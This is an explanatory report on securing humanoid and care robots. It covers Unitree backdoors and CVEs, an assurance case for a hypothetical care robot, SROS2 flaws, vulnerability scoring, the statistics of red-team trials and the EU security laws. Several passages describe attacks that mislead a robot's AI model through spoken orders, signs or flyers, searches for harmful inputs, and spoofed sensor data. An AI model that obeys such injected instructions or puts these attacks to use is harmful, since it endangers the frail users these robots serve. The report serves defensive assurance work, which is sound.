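In *The Future of Humanoid Robotics*, Recorded Future also expects China to lead the industry. It cites a forecast of 300 million humanoids in China but calls such numbers "highly speculative". It says humanoids will "almost certainly" be vulnerable to attacks, including hijacking and botnets (networks of infected machines that an attacker controls together). Recorded Future sells information about cyber threats, so it benefits from such warnings, but the flaws already found in Unitree's robots support this one.

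It is much harder to show that a maker intends to misuse its robots. Anyone who found the web interface of the Go1's remote-access service could see where the robot dogs were and watch live video from those online, without logging in. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been exposed at some point. John Moolenaar, the chair of the US House committee on China, called the backdoor intentional. But Andreas Makris, one of the two researchers who found it, told Axios that he couldn't tell whether it was deliberate or the result of "sloppy programming". A backdoor that anyone can use is also a poor tool for a secret service, because rival services can use it too.

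Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1 sent sensor and status readings to outside servers every 300 seconds without telling its owner or getting consent. This doesn't show that a government reads the data, though a government with power over the maker could ask for it.

In peacetime, such a government would have good reason to prefer spying to violence, because spying might go unnoticed for years, while a single coordinated attack would probably end the maker's exports. In a war, the maker would lose those exports anyway, so the government might no longer hold back. The same reasoning applies to robots from any country whose government can compel a company to cooperate. For a military base or a power station, testing a robot before buying it isn't enough, because a later update can change what it does. The site can approve each update itself and keep the robot off the internet,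 or it can buy a simpler machine.

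## How to show that a robot is secure enough

In security assurance, a robot's maker names the attackers it has prepared for and produces evidence that they would fail. No maker can prove that a robot will resist every possible attack. The evidence can be strong for a small, simple part such as a speed limiter, but it is much weaker for the AI model that decides what the robot does, especially if the model changes after the tests.

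The maker starts with a threat model, which describes the attackers. The maker then ranks the harms they could cause and sets requirements to prevent the worst. It builds defences, tests them by attacking the robot, and argues from the results that the robot is fit to sell. After an update, the maker has to repeat every step the update affects.

### A care robot and its attackers

A hypothetical care robot lifts an elderly woman from her bed into a wheelchair, brings her drinks and medicine, and follows spoken orders. A carer can control it remotely, and the maker updates it over the internet. The maker wants to claim that no outsider can make the robot injure its user.

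Nobody can test this claim until the maker defines "outsider". The threat model here covers a neighbour within radio range, a criminal who breaks into the cloud service, a visitor who talks to the robot or shows it a sign, and anyone who tampers with a supplier's software. It leaves out burglars who take the robot apart and the maker's own staff. A maker may exclude these attackers but has to say so, because a buyer may be worried about them.

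*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends narrowing the main claim further by specifying the software and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions, who may give orders and how much risk is acceptable. The care robot's claim might cover version 4.2 when it lifts people weighing up to 100 kilograms in homes with level floors.

The maker then ranks the harms:

| Harm | How an outsider could cause it | Reason for the rank |
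|---|---|---|
| Dropping the user | A false command to let go during a lift | It could kill her, and nobody would have time to help |
| Hitting or squeezing her | Commands for too much speed or force | It could break bones |
| Giving her the wrong medicine | A misleading order or label | She or the carer might notice in time |
| Leaving her in bed | Shutting the robot down | It becomes dangerous only after some hours |

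Robots usually stop when something goes wrong, but stopping while holding someone in the air creates a new danger. A requirement might therefore be that the robot lowers the person within 15 seconds of detecting an intrusion, before stopping. An engineer can test that, unlike a requirement that the robot be "secure". For limits on force, *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points to an ISO specification that lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can take from a robot. Those limits were developed for industrial workplaces, so a frail user may need lower ones.

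### Breaking the claim into parts

The maker sets out its argument in an assurance case, which links a claim about the robot to the evidence for it. As *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) explains, the maker divides the main claim into subclaims, and divides those again, until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. The care robot's case could look like this:

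| Subclaim | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorised people and programs can command the robot | Attempts to connect without valid credentials | Stolen credentials |
| The robot runs only software the maker approved | Attempts to install altered and outdated updates | Tampering before the maker approves the software |
| The arms never exceed a safe speed and force | Tests and a mathematical proof of a separate limiter | Harm that needs little speed or force |
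| The robot never lets go until something else supports the user | Lifts with a weighted dummy, and a separate load sensor | A false reading from that sensor |
| Nobody can mislead the AI model into a harmful plan | Attacks by testers, and a program that checks plans | Attacks that nobody tried |
| After a fault or intrusion, the robot puts the user down safely | Faults that testers cause during lifts | Faults that nobody caused |

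The subclaim about the AI model is the weakest. If a visitor convinces the robot that the evening pills are the morning pills, it can hand over the wrong pills even though it moves gently and runs approved software with valid credentials. Checking the robot's plan catches only some unsafe actions. According to *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), an action can match the user's words and intentions and still be physically unsafe, because language leaves out force, friction and timing. For example, a robot told to "help her sit up" could injure the woman's shoulder by pulling her arm too fast.

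The maker can strengthen the case by relying less on the model. A locked dispenser that releases only the right pills at the right hour protects the person taking them even if the model has been manipulated. Each such device moves a harm out of the fifth row of the table, because an engineer can test whether the device prevents it.

The maker also has to check whether its defences could fail together. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past the credentials and a 10% chance of defeating the limiter, the chance of doing both is 1% if the two are independent. If both defences run on the same computer, an intruder who controls it may be able to switch them both off, and the chance rises towards 10%. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against combining evidence without looking for such common causes of failure.

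Robot makers buy many parts from other companies. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes modular cases, in which a maker builds its argument on those of its suppliers. An arm supplier might show that its arm never pushes harder than a set limit. The care robot's maker can rely on that result only if the supplier's assumptions also hold in the finished robot. One such assumption might be that nobody can change the arm's settings over the network.

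### Securing the messages inside the robot

The care robot's programs exchange messages through the ROS 2 middleware. ROS 2's security features, known as SROS2, give a program or group of programs a certificate, a private key and a signed list of permissions. The permissions can let the camera program send pictures but not motor commands. Receiving programs can check who sent a message, and encryption keeps others from reading it. *SROS2* (2022) presents tools that create these files and can work out the permissions from the messages a running robot exchanges. This saves labour, but a developer should still review the list because it may include access that a program uses but doesn't need.

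According to the official ROS 2 documentation, ROS 2's security features are off by default. Even when a developer turns them on, a program with faulty security files still starts, without protection, unless the developer also chooses a strict setting. An assessor should therefore test the robot as sold, by starting a program without valid security files and confirming that it fails to start. The assessor should also check that the robot doesn't contain the private keys that sign certificates and permissions. According to the ROS 2 design documents, developers should remove these keys before putting the security files on a robot, because anyone who found them could create new identities.

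Makers sometimes leave out the protection. *CVE-2026-27509* (NVD, 2026), an entry in the US vulnerability database, describes a message channel on Unitree's Go2 robot dog that accepted program code without checking the sender. An attacker on the network could link the code to a button on the owner's controller, and it ran with full rights when the owner pressed the button. *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* (Sakib, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) reports that complicated setup and slower messages discourage developers from using SROS2.

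*On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reported four flaws in SROS2, which mattered most where an attacker already controlled one robot in a group. When an owner withdrew a permission, a hijacked robot could keep using a copy of the old permission file, because its signature was still valid. It could also keep the old permissions in force by not restarting the affected program. The other two flaws revealed information about other programs. The ROS 2 developers responded with instructions for revoking certificates by hand, but at the time they had no complete, automatic solution.

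Sakib and colleagues built a tampered version of the SROS2 tools that copied each new set of keys to an attacker on the local network. The attacker used these keys to join the network of a small driverless test vehicle as a trusted program and send false data 60 times a second. When the attacker reported a nearby stop sign as 5 metres away, the vehicle failed to stop.

The team suggests rejecting physically implausible values, but 5 metres is a plausible distance, so that check alone would probably have missed this attack. To catch it, a program would have to check whether the distance shrank as the vehicle moved, or compare it with another sensor's reading. SROS2 can't help because it protects a message in transit but doesn't check whether the message was true when it was sent, as Shen and colleagues showed with their forged arm readings.

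### Updates and separate safety functions

To support the subclaim about approved software, testers can offer the care robot three updates: one with a single altered byte, one signed with the wrong key, and one that is genuine but old. The robot should refuse all three. Some current products would fail this test. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the exoskeleton they studied protected its updates only with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file. A checksum catches accidental damage, but an attacker who changes the file can calculate a new one. The window-cleaning robot's update service accepted arbitrary test data without checking a signature.

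Old updates are dangerous because their signatures remain valid after someone discovers a flaw in them, as with old permission files in SROS2. A robot can block old updates by storing the number of its newest version in protected memory and refusing any update with a lower number.

To catch tampering that happened before the maker signed the software, Sakib and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, among other measures. Two teams compile the same source code on separate computers and compare the results byte for byte. A difference may reveal tampering on one of the computers, but the comparison won't detect malicious code in the source, because both programs will contain it.

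The maker should therefore assume that an attacker may get in, and keep the functions that prevent injury separate from the rest of the system. Researchers showed why when they used a Jeep Cherokee's wireless connection to reach the network that controlled its engine, brakes and steering. Carmakers then began isolating critical controls from the entertainment system and other non-essential connections, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (2024).

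The care robot's force limiter and grip lock would run on a small separate controller with its own load sensor, so the main computer couldn't change the limits. Feng and colleagues propose reaction time as one measure of such safeguards. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels 5 millimetres before a safeguard with a reaction time of 20 milliseconds begins to act, and 5 centimetres if the reaction time is 200 milliseconds.

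A small controller is also much easier to test. If it receives speed commands as 16-bit numbers, there are only 65,536 possible commands, and testers can try them all in under two hours at ten per second. This test is complete only if the controller's response doesn't depend on earlier commands, which is a good reason to keep the design simple.

### Monitoring and recovery

Some attacks will get past the tests, so the robot needs a way to detect them during use. The care robot could record refused credentials, unexpected programs and differences between ordered and measured movement. It could also check for conditions outside the approved claim, such as a user who weighs 110 kilograms. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats such a change as a reason to restrict the robot or assess it again, even without an attack.

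The robot's response can depend on the evidence of an attack. After a few refused logins, it might block remote control but go on helping the user. If an unknown program starts sending arm commands, the robot should put the user down, stop and call the carer over a separate connection. Before the robot returns to work, the maker has to reinstall clean software and replace the robot's credentials, or the intruder can log back in.

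Feng and colleagues suggest measuring recovery by causing faults and recording how often the fallback works and how long it takes. Testers could cut the care robot's connection, crash its main program or falsify a sensor reading at different points as it lifts a dummy. If the robot lowers the dummy safely in 297 of 300 trials, the three failures deserve more attention than the 99% success rate, because an attacker would try to reproduce them.

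An attacker may also set off the alarm repeatedly so that the robot never gets her out of bed. The assurance case therefore has to include a person who will come when the robot calls.

### Scoring the flaws that testers find

Testers usually find more flaws than a maker can repair at once. Most of the industry ranks them with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Version 4.0 is the newest, but version 3.1 was still the most used in 2024, according to *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024). For a flaw that affects only the component it is in, version 3 works as follows:

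exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

The score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. A flaw with no impact scores 0. AV stands for how close the attacker has to be, AC for how complicated the attack is, PR for the access the attacker must already have and UI for whether a user has to do something. C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each between 0 and 0.56.

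If the care robot accepted arm commands over Bluetooth without a login, its exploitability would be 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 2.84. If the only impact counted were a total loss of integrity, the impact would be 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The score would be 6.5, or "medium". The formula has no term for physical harm such as a broken arm. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), a comparison of four scoring systems, describes the same three components of impact.

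Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, proposed a robot version called RVSS. It adds 1.2 × H to the part of the impact formula in brackets, where H is 0.35 if the flaw could hurt people and 0.15 if it could damage the surroundings. For a newly reported flaw of the kind above, the results are:

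| Possible physical harm | CVSS 3 | RVSS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Damage to the surroundings | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Injury to a person | 6.5 | 9.2 |

RVSS also accounts for how long a flaw has been known and whether strangers can touch the robot. It can give a lower score too. The score for one flaw, found mostly in small educational robots, fell from 9.1 to 7.7 because an attacker would usually need to be nearby and have physical access.

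The weights of 0.35 and 0.15 in RVSS are a weakness because the team doesn't derive them from injury data. Another is the maximum score of 10. A flaw in a slow telepresence robot rose from 8.8 to 10, although the team saw little danger to people or surroundings, so a flaw in a much more dangerous machine couldn't score higher. RVSS is therefore more useful as a reminder to ask about injury than as an exact measure.

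CVSS 4.0 partly closes the gap. It adds safety to two optional groups of metrics, according to FIRST, the organisation behind CVSS, quoted in SecurityWeek. In one group, a maker can label the possible harm as "negligible" or "present", following categories set out in *Safety*, a page from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws. The security company Sysdig notes that this label doesn't change the final score. The other group lets the robot's owner adjust the score, and CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* includes a value for flaws that could predictably injure someone. A care home can therefore raise the score for its own robots, but the published base score stays the same.

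A flaw that gave full control of several Unitree models, including the G1 humanoid, scored 7.3 under CVSS version 3, according to INCIBE. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) gives a score of 8.7 under version 4.0 to another flaw that gave full control of the G1 EDU. The versions aren't directly comparable, and neither score measures how badly the robot could hurt someone. CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* offers a separate scale for physical harm, whose highest level includes several deaths. The care robot's maker could first group flaws by their level on such a scale, then use CVSS to rank them within each level.

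Scores for whole robots need even more caution. Surve and colleagues compared the defences of three humanoids, Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit, with their own catalogue of attacks and gave the robots security maturity scores between 39.9% and 79.5%. Such scores can show a maker which defences are missing. But a score of 79.5% doesn't necessarily mean that a robot stops four attacks out of five, and an attacker may need only one that works.

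### What 300 clean trials prove

One successful attack is enough to disprove the care robot's main claim. A series of failed attacks is harder to interpret. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give such a clean result 5% of the time comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an attack fails in all of 300 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3/300, or 1%. At three minutes per trial, this takes 15 hours. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without a success, or almost two years of non-stop testing. Testers also have to vary the conditions, because 300 repetitions in one room with one dummy aren't 300 independent trials of the attack in people's homes.

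The rule works well for accidents, if the trials resemble the situations the robot will meet. But an attacker doesn't choose situations at random. If 100 out of a million possible combinations of spoken words and objects in view make the care robot let go too early, a random trial has a 0.01% chance of hitting one. 300 random trials would then all pass 97% of the time, and the testers would correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. But an attacker who finds one of the 100 combinations can keep using it, with a success rate near 100%.

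The robot's security then depends on the cost of the search. The table uses invented prices of $5 for a human attempt and one cent for an AI program's attempt in a simulator.

| Random attempts by the attacker | Chance of finding a harmful combination | Cost with people | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | $1,500 | $3 |
| 10,000 | 63% | $50,000 | $100 |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | $250,000 | $500 |

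Real attackers can do better than random attempts with an optimisation program, which uses each result to choose the next attempt. One detector had caught most of the earlier attacks, but researchers used such a program to get past it with the umbrella that lured drones closer.

The maker can run the same search before selling the robot. If it finds and repairs 90 of the 100 combinations, an attacker needs about 100,000 random attempts on average instead of 10,000, which raises the AI bill from $100 to $1,000. The repairs make the attack harder but don't show that no outsider can cause the injury. The separate grip lock supports that claim better, because it has to keep the hand closed whichever combination the attacker finds.

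### Formal proof, human testers and AI testers

A maker has three main ways to look for remaining flaws, and they produce different kinds of evidence:

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A stated property holds in every situation that a mathematical model covers | Whether the model matches the robot, and whether the property is the right one |
| Human red team | A particular attack works on the real machine | How many other attacks would work |
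| AI red team | A particular attack works, or a search of known size found none | Attacks outside the program's abilities, especially physical ones |

For the care robot, a formal proof might show that the grip never opens while the load sensor reads more than 5 kilograms. Engineers can prove this for a small controller by checking every state it can reach, or by deriving the property logically. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) combine both methods in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*. Their system uses templates to turn written requirements into formal statements, checks these against a model of the control software and adds the results to the assurance case. Even if the proof is valid, the robot could still drop a person if an attacker made the sensor read zero, or if the person's sleeve slipped through the robot's fingers.

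Checking larger software requires simplification. Deng and colleagues extracted 23 key functions from the more than 500,000 lines of code in ROS 2, then checked a model with two programs and two message channels. Their method is designed to report only violations that can occur, but it can't find all of them, because no general procedure can verify such a system for every possible number of programs. The method was very good at finding flaws, but a clean result would not have proved SROS2 secure.

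Human testers can combine methods that a formal model leaves out. They might phone the carer to get a password, hide a speaker under the bed or notice that a visitor can reach the load sensor's cable. They are expensive, though, and a maker can't hire a team for every small update.

AI testers are well suited to repeated testing. A maker can run a hacking agent overnight after each update and record the model, the budget and the number of attempts. If 10,000 attempts fail, that is useful evidence that the robot can resist an attacker with similar tools and a similar budget. The evidence loses value when a better model comes out, even if the robot hasn't changed, so the assurance case should give it an expiry date.

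### When the AI model changes after approval

The tests an assessor used to approve the care robot may no longer apply once its AI model changes. The maker may retrain the model, a supplier may replace it in the cloud, or the robot may learn from its user. Nobody can tell from the size of the change whether the tests still apply, because a little extra training for a new chore could also change how the robot responds to a stranger's order.

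*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes that the assurance case state in advance which changes require a new assessment. For the care robot, a new voice might need none, while a new planning model would need a full round of test attacks. The maker could disable lifting until the new model has passed. The rule is clear, but someone has to predict which changes matter. It also does little for a robot that learns continuously, because each lesson changes the model slightly.

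Automation reduces the work of repeated assessment. Yan and colleagues' method can help keep formal evidence up to date as control software changes, but it works on a structured model of that software, not on a large neural network. For the network, the maker can repeat the attack trials, which takes 780 hours a year at 300 three-minute trials a week.

An insecure model can pass a test by luck if the maker keeps repeating it. A model that fails in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If the maker retrains after each failed test and the new versions are no better, there is an even chance that at least one of the first 14 versions will pass. An assessor should therefore ask to see the failed tests as well as the final result, and keep some trials secret so that the maker can't train the model to pass them.

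The most dependable proposal is to make the safety argument rely as little as possible on the AI model, because the model changes. Feng and colleagues recommend safeguards that block unsafe commands while the robot is running, built in hardware where the risk calls for it. If the limiter, grip lock and pill dispenser stay the same when the maker replaces the model, most of the evidence for them remains valid. In a modular assurance case, the maker then has to redo the part about the model and check that the new model still meets the assumptions in the other parts.

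Such safeguards cover only the harms that engineers thought of and could express as a limit. The care robot also talks to its user, and an outsider who misleads a new model might get it to tell her that the wheelchair's brakes are on when they aren't. She could then fall without the robot moving. The maker could fit a sensor and a separate light that shows whether the brakes are on. For most of the other things the robot might say to her, the maker would still have to rely on testing the model again after every change.

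## Standards, laws and the repair of robots already sold

The European Union will require robot makers to design secure machines and to fix flaws in them for years after selling them. Most of these duties begin in 2027 or later, and they largely exclude robots sold before then. As of December 2026, a maker that learns of an attack on its robots must report it within 24 hours, but the same law doesn't yet require it to supply a fix.

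### Which rules apply in December 2026

Three EU laws matter most. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of most hardware and software that can connect to a network. The Machinery Regulation covers the physical safety of machines, including injuries that an attacker causes. The AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. They take effect in stages:

| Date | What starts to apply |
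|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: makers report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including its security clauses |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk AI in listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: secure design, updates and support |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. Equivalent rules for AI in machines |

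EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for listed uses by 16 months and those for products by a year. It did not change the Machinery Regulation's start date, although industry groups had asked for a delay to the security clauses. There is no transition period, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Robots that reach the market from 20 January 2027 must meet the new rules, even if identical ones were sold earlier under the old directive.

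Since August 2025, rules under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive have required internet-connected radio products, including robots, to protect networks and personal data. The rules set no minimum period for security updates.

### Reports now, repairs later

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, published on EUR-Lex, will require makers to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The maker of an industrial arm that customers expect to use for 15 years can't simply stop after five. Makers will also have to keep each security update available for at least ten years and tell buyers the month and year in which support ends.

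Makers must also have a procedure for handling flaws that outsiders report. Hypershell told the researchers who tested its exoskeleton that it wasn't accepting such reports, a policy it would need to change to keep selling in the EU.

These duties apply to products that reach the market from 11 December 2027, and to older products only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. The reporting duty, however, is already in force and covers older robots too. Before it took effect, companies mostly disclosed vulnerabilities voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*).

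A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability has to send an early warning within 24 hours and fuller information within 72. It sends both through a single reporting platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available, so a maker that has neither faces no deadline for it. The maker also has to warn affected users, and if it doesn't, the authorities can.

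"Actively exploited" means that there is reliable evidence of a malicious actor using the flaw without the system owner's permission. The Shark flaw exposed hundreds of thousands of vacuums, but it probably would not have met this test because nobody had found evidence of a malicious attack. The misuse of Unitree's remote-access tunnel probably would have met it, if the company's account was right. The threshold limits the number of minor reports the authorities receive, but it depends on makers noticing attacks, which robots often don't record.

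The Act does not cover cars, medical devices or certified aircraft, which have their own laws, or products made exclusively for defence. A surgical robot is therefore covered by medical device law, while a robot vacuum comes under the Act.

### Machines that have to withstand attackers

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (EUR-Lex, 2023), requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. Connecting another device must not make the machine dangerous, and makers must protect safety-critical software and data against corruption. The machine must also collect evidence when someone changes its software or settings.

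That evidence would help an owner find out whether an attacker caused a fall. It would be much less useful after a prompt injection, because a flyer or spoken order can change what a robot does without changing its software.

The regulation excludes motor vehicles, aircraft, most household appliances, and machines specially designed for the military or police. Its security clauses therefore do not apply to robot vacuums or to robot dogs designed for soldiers.

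Article 15 of the AI Act deals more directly with attacks on AI models. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life, and their makers to take appropriate measures against manipulated training data, tampered pre-trained models, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but its general duty to resist outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs is broad enough to include it.

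Under the Omnibus, this article no longer applies directly to machines. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, explains that lawmakers wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped, but nobody can confirm this until the Commission has written the new requirements.

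The Omnibus's narrower definition of a safety function may matter more. Under it, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it serves only automation or convenience. A camera system that stops a care robot when someone gets too close clearly qualifies. The maker could argue that the language model planning the robot's chores does not, even though an attacker would probably target that model.

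Some of the law would still apply to the planning model. The Machinery Regulation bars machines with self-evolving behaviour from acting beyond their "defined task and movement space". But a robot could hand someone the wrong pills without breaking this rule if it was doing a defined task in its usual place.

### Who checks the maker's work

In many cases, makers check their own products' compliance. The Cyber Resilience Act requires an outside assessment only for certain listed products, such as firewalls. The European Commission's 2022 proposal had put robot controllers on the list, but the final Act leaves them out. Building a listed component into a robot doesn't make the whole robot subject to the stricter procedure.

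The Machinery Regulation is stricter about machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions. It puts them in its highest-risk category. According to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, machines in this category must always be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved for this work. Makers can assess machines in the next category themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

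The outside check covers only the AI system with the safety function. For the care robot, a notified body might examine the person detector while the maker does its own assessment of the planner. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, manufacturers also complained that nobody had settled what these AI categories mean. A neural network that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory is a borderline case.

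### The dispute over cost and delay

Manufacturers of machine tools, construction equipment, garden machines and lifting equipment asked the Commission to postpone the security clauses until 11 December 2027. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) argues that standards will arrive too late and that manufacturers will have to do the work twice, for two laws that start less than 11 months apart.

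The estimated cost is more than €1 million for each platform, a basic design that several products may share. The itemised costs add up to €1.33 million, of which €1.2 million pays six full-time employees for two years, so the estimate depends almost entirely on whether a maker needs that many people. Spread over 10,000 robots, the total comes to €133 each, which is tolerable for a humanoid. A small company that sells 200 specialised machines would have to add €6,650 to the price of each.

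Some makers expect duplicated work to cost another €5 million, but the paper also calls 70% of these costs "generic and unavoidable". If makers would have to pay that 70% anyway, aligning the dates could save at most €1.5 million.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay. It argues that makers have known about the requirements for years, and that those who haven't acted would waste any extra time. It also argues that buyers would struggle to tell protected machines from unprotected ones. ETUC overstates the existing duty when it says remotely accessible machines must be free of security vulnerabilities, since no maker could guarantee that. But its point about buyers is strong, because a factory may use a machine for decades.

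Makers have the better argument on standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Without one, it has to devise its own proof, which the authorities may not accept. IBF Solutions reports that the machinery security clauses are about to apply while EN 50742, the standard for them, is still a final draft. For the Cyber Resilience Act, Poireault (2026) reports in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that the standards body ETSI began approving 17 standards in August. The first European standard supporting the Act appeared on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, leaving makers just under 13 months before the main duties begin.

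### Vehicles, drones and the country of origin

Driverless cars have had binding security rules for longer. UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life and to show how they have dealt with those risks in each vehicle type. Regulation No. 156 requires them to know which vehicles a software update suits, check whether it affects anything the authorities approved, and make sure it installs safely. The EU has applied both regulations to all new cars since July 2024, with an approval authority checking compliance, but there are no equivalent rules for humanoids.

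The United States has no general law on robot security, and its main recent measures concern where products come from. A 2025 Commerce Department rule bans certain connected-car software and hardware with links to China or Russia, starting with software in model year 2027. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made drone models, with some exemptions. These measures address the danger of a foreign government misusing a maker's update channel, but they don't address security flaws in American robots, such as a missing login.

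China has mandatory standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates that have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Its 2021 vulnerability rules affect more robots. They require makers of network products to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. This gives the government an early overview, but also details of flaws that makers haven't fixed. The Chinese government could therefore learn of a flaw in a Chinese humanoid months before European owners do.

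### What the standards cover

Laws usually state a goal and leave the engineering to standards. VDE's *Safety of machinery* (2026) describes the scope of EN 50742, which covers accidental and deliberate corruption that makes machines dangerous. The other main standards for robots and vehicles are older or broader, apart from one that is still in development:

| Standard | Scope | Binding? | Attacks on AI models? |
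|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots and their installation | No, though buyers often require it | No specific tests. It considers cyber threats that affect safety |
| IEC 62443 | Industrial control systems, from parts to whole plants | No, unless a contract or law requires it | Not specifically |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Electronics in road vehicles, from design to disposal | No, but carmakers use it to support approval under UN rules | Its risk method can include them, but it sets no tests for them |
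| EN 50742 (final draft) | Corruption of machines' hardware, software and data | No, but it is meant to support the Machinery Regulation | Tampering with a model may count. A misleading sign probably doesn't |
| ISO 25785-1 (in development) | Robots that actively keep their balance, including legged ones | No | Not its focus, which is physical safety |

A maker could follow every relevant standard in the table and still sell a robot that obeys instructions printed on a stranger's flyer. The humanoid standard is needed for a separate problem with emergency stops. Cutting the power makes an industrial arm safe, but a humanoid without power may fall on someone, so humanoids need new rules for stopping safely.

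### One flaw, from discovery to public notice

Suppose a researcher discovers that the arms of the care robot from the previous section accept Bluetooth commands without a login. She reports this privately and gives the maker the common 90 days before she publishes. The maker reproduces the attack and finds the fault in a supplier's Bluetooth software. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker would have to tell the supplier and share any repair it develops, which could protect other companies' robots too.

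Adding a login may take a programmer a few days. A phone maker could then test the new software and send it out, but the care robot's maker also has to test whether the repair affects how the robot moves. For example, the login check might delay an order to stop. The maker may have to repeat hundreds of lifts with a dummy before releasing the update.

A care robot can't restart while it is holding someone, so a software update has to wait until it is idle. Some care homes keep their robots off the internet for security, so a technician has to visit to update them. Carmakers have also had to deliver fixes offline. After researchers hijacked a Jeep Cherokee in 2015, its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles and sent owners USB sticks with the software fix.

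Once a fix is available, the Act will require the maker to publish information about the flaw, though the maker can wait until users have had a chance to install the update. Owners can learn from this information why they should update quickly, but it also helps attackers and their AI agents, which puts robots that can't update quickly in more danger than before.

The invented figures below show where the exposure comes from in a fleet of 10,000 robots:

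| Robots | Number | Average days exposed | Robot-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the fix is ready | 10,000 | 90 | 900,000 |
| Online, after the fix | 8,000 | 4 | 32,000 |
| Waiting for a technician | 1,500 | 90 | 135,000 |
| Never updated, in use for five more years | 500 | 1,825 | 912,500 |

The 5% of robots that nobody updates account for 46% of total exposure. Updating half of them would reduce exposure about as much as developing the fix in half the time. To reach these robots, a maker needs to know who owns them, which is difficult when people resell them.

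Repairs may become impossible if the maker closes. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was shutting down and that Moxie, its companion robot for children, would stop working without its cloud service. A robot that doesn't need the cloud can keep working for years with flaws that nobody repairs. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a maker that is closing down to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but it doesn't require anyone to take over the updates.

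Digital signatures make repairs by anyone other than the maker harder, because a robot that accepts only software signed with the maker's private key will reject anyone else's fix. Publishing the key would let attackers sign updates too. The maker would do better to leave the key and source code with a trusted organisation, or to let owners approve new software by pressing a button inside the robot. Someone with physical access to the robot could misuse the button, but that risk is probably better than leaving a physically strong robot without repairs.

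### When AI finds flaws faster than makers repair them

Repairs to robots are already slow, and one large database has confirmed fixes for only about half of the robot flaws it lists. AI agents could add to the backlog by finding flaws faster than makers repair them. If agents find 12 flaws a month in a maker's products and the maker repairs 8, 48 will be waiting after a year. If AI then helps the maker repair 15 a month while agents still find 12, the maker will clear that backlog in 16 months.

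Physical testing limits how far AI can speed this up, because lifting a test dummy takes as long as before. The maker can combine many repairs in one update and repeat the tests once, but an urgent repair then has to wait for the others. Keeping the force limiter and grip lock on a separate controller also helps, because a Bluetooth repair then can't affect them and the maker can skip most of the test lifts.

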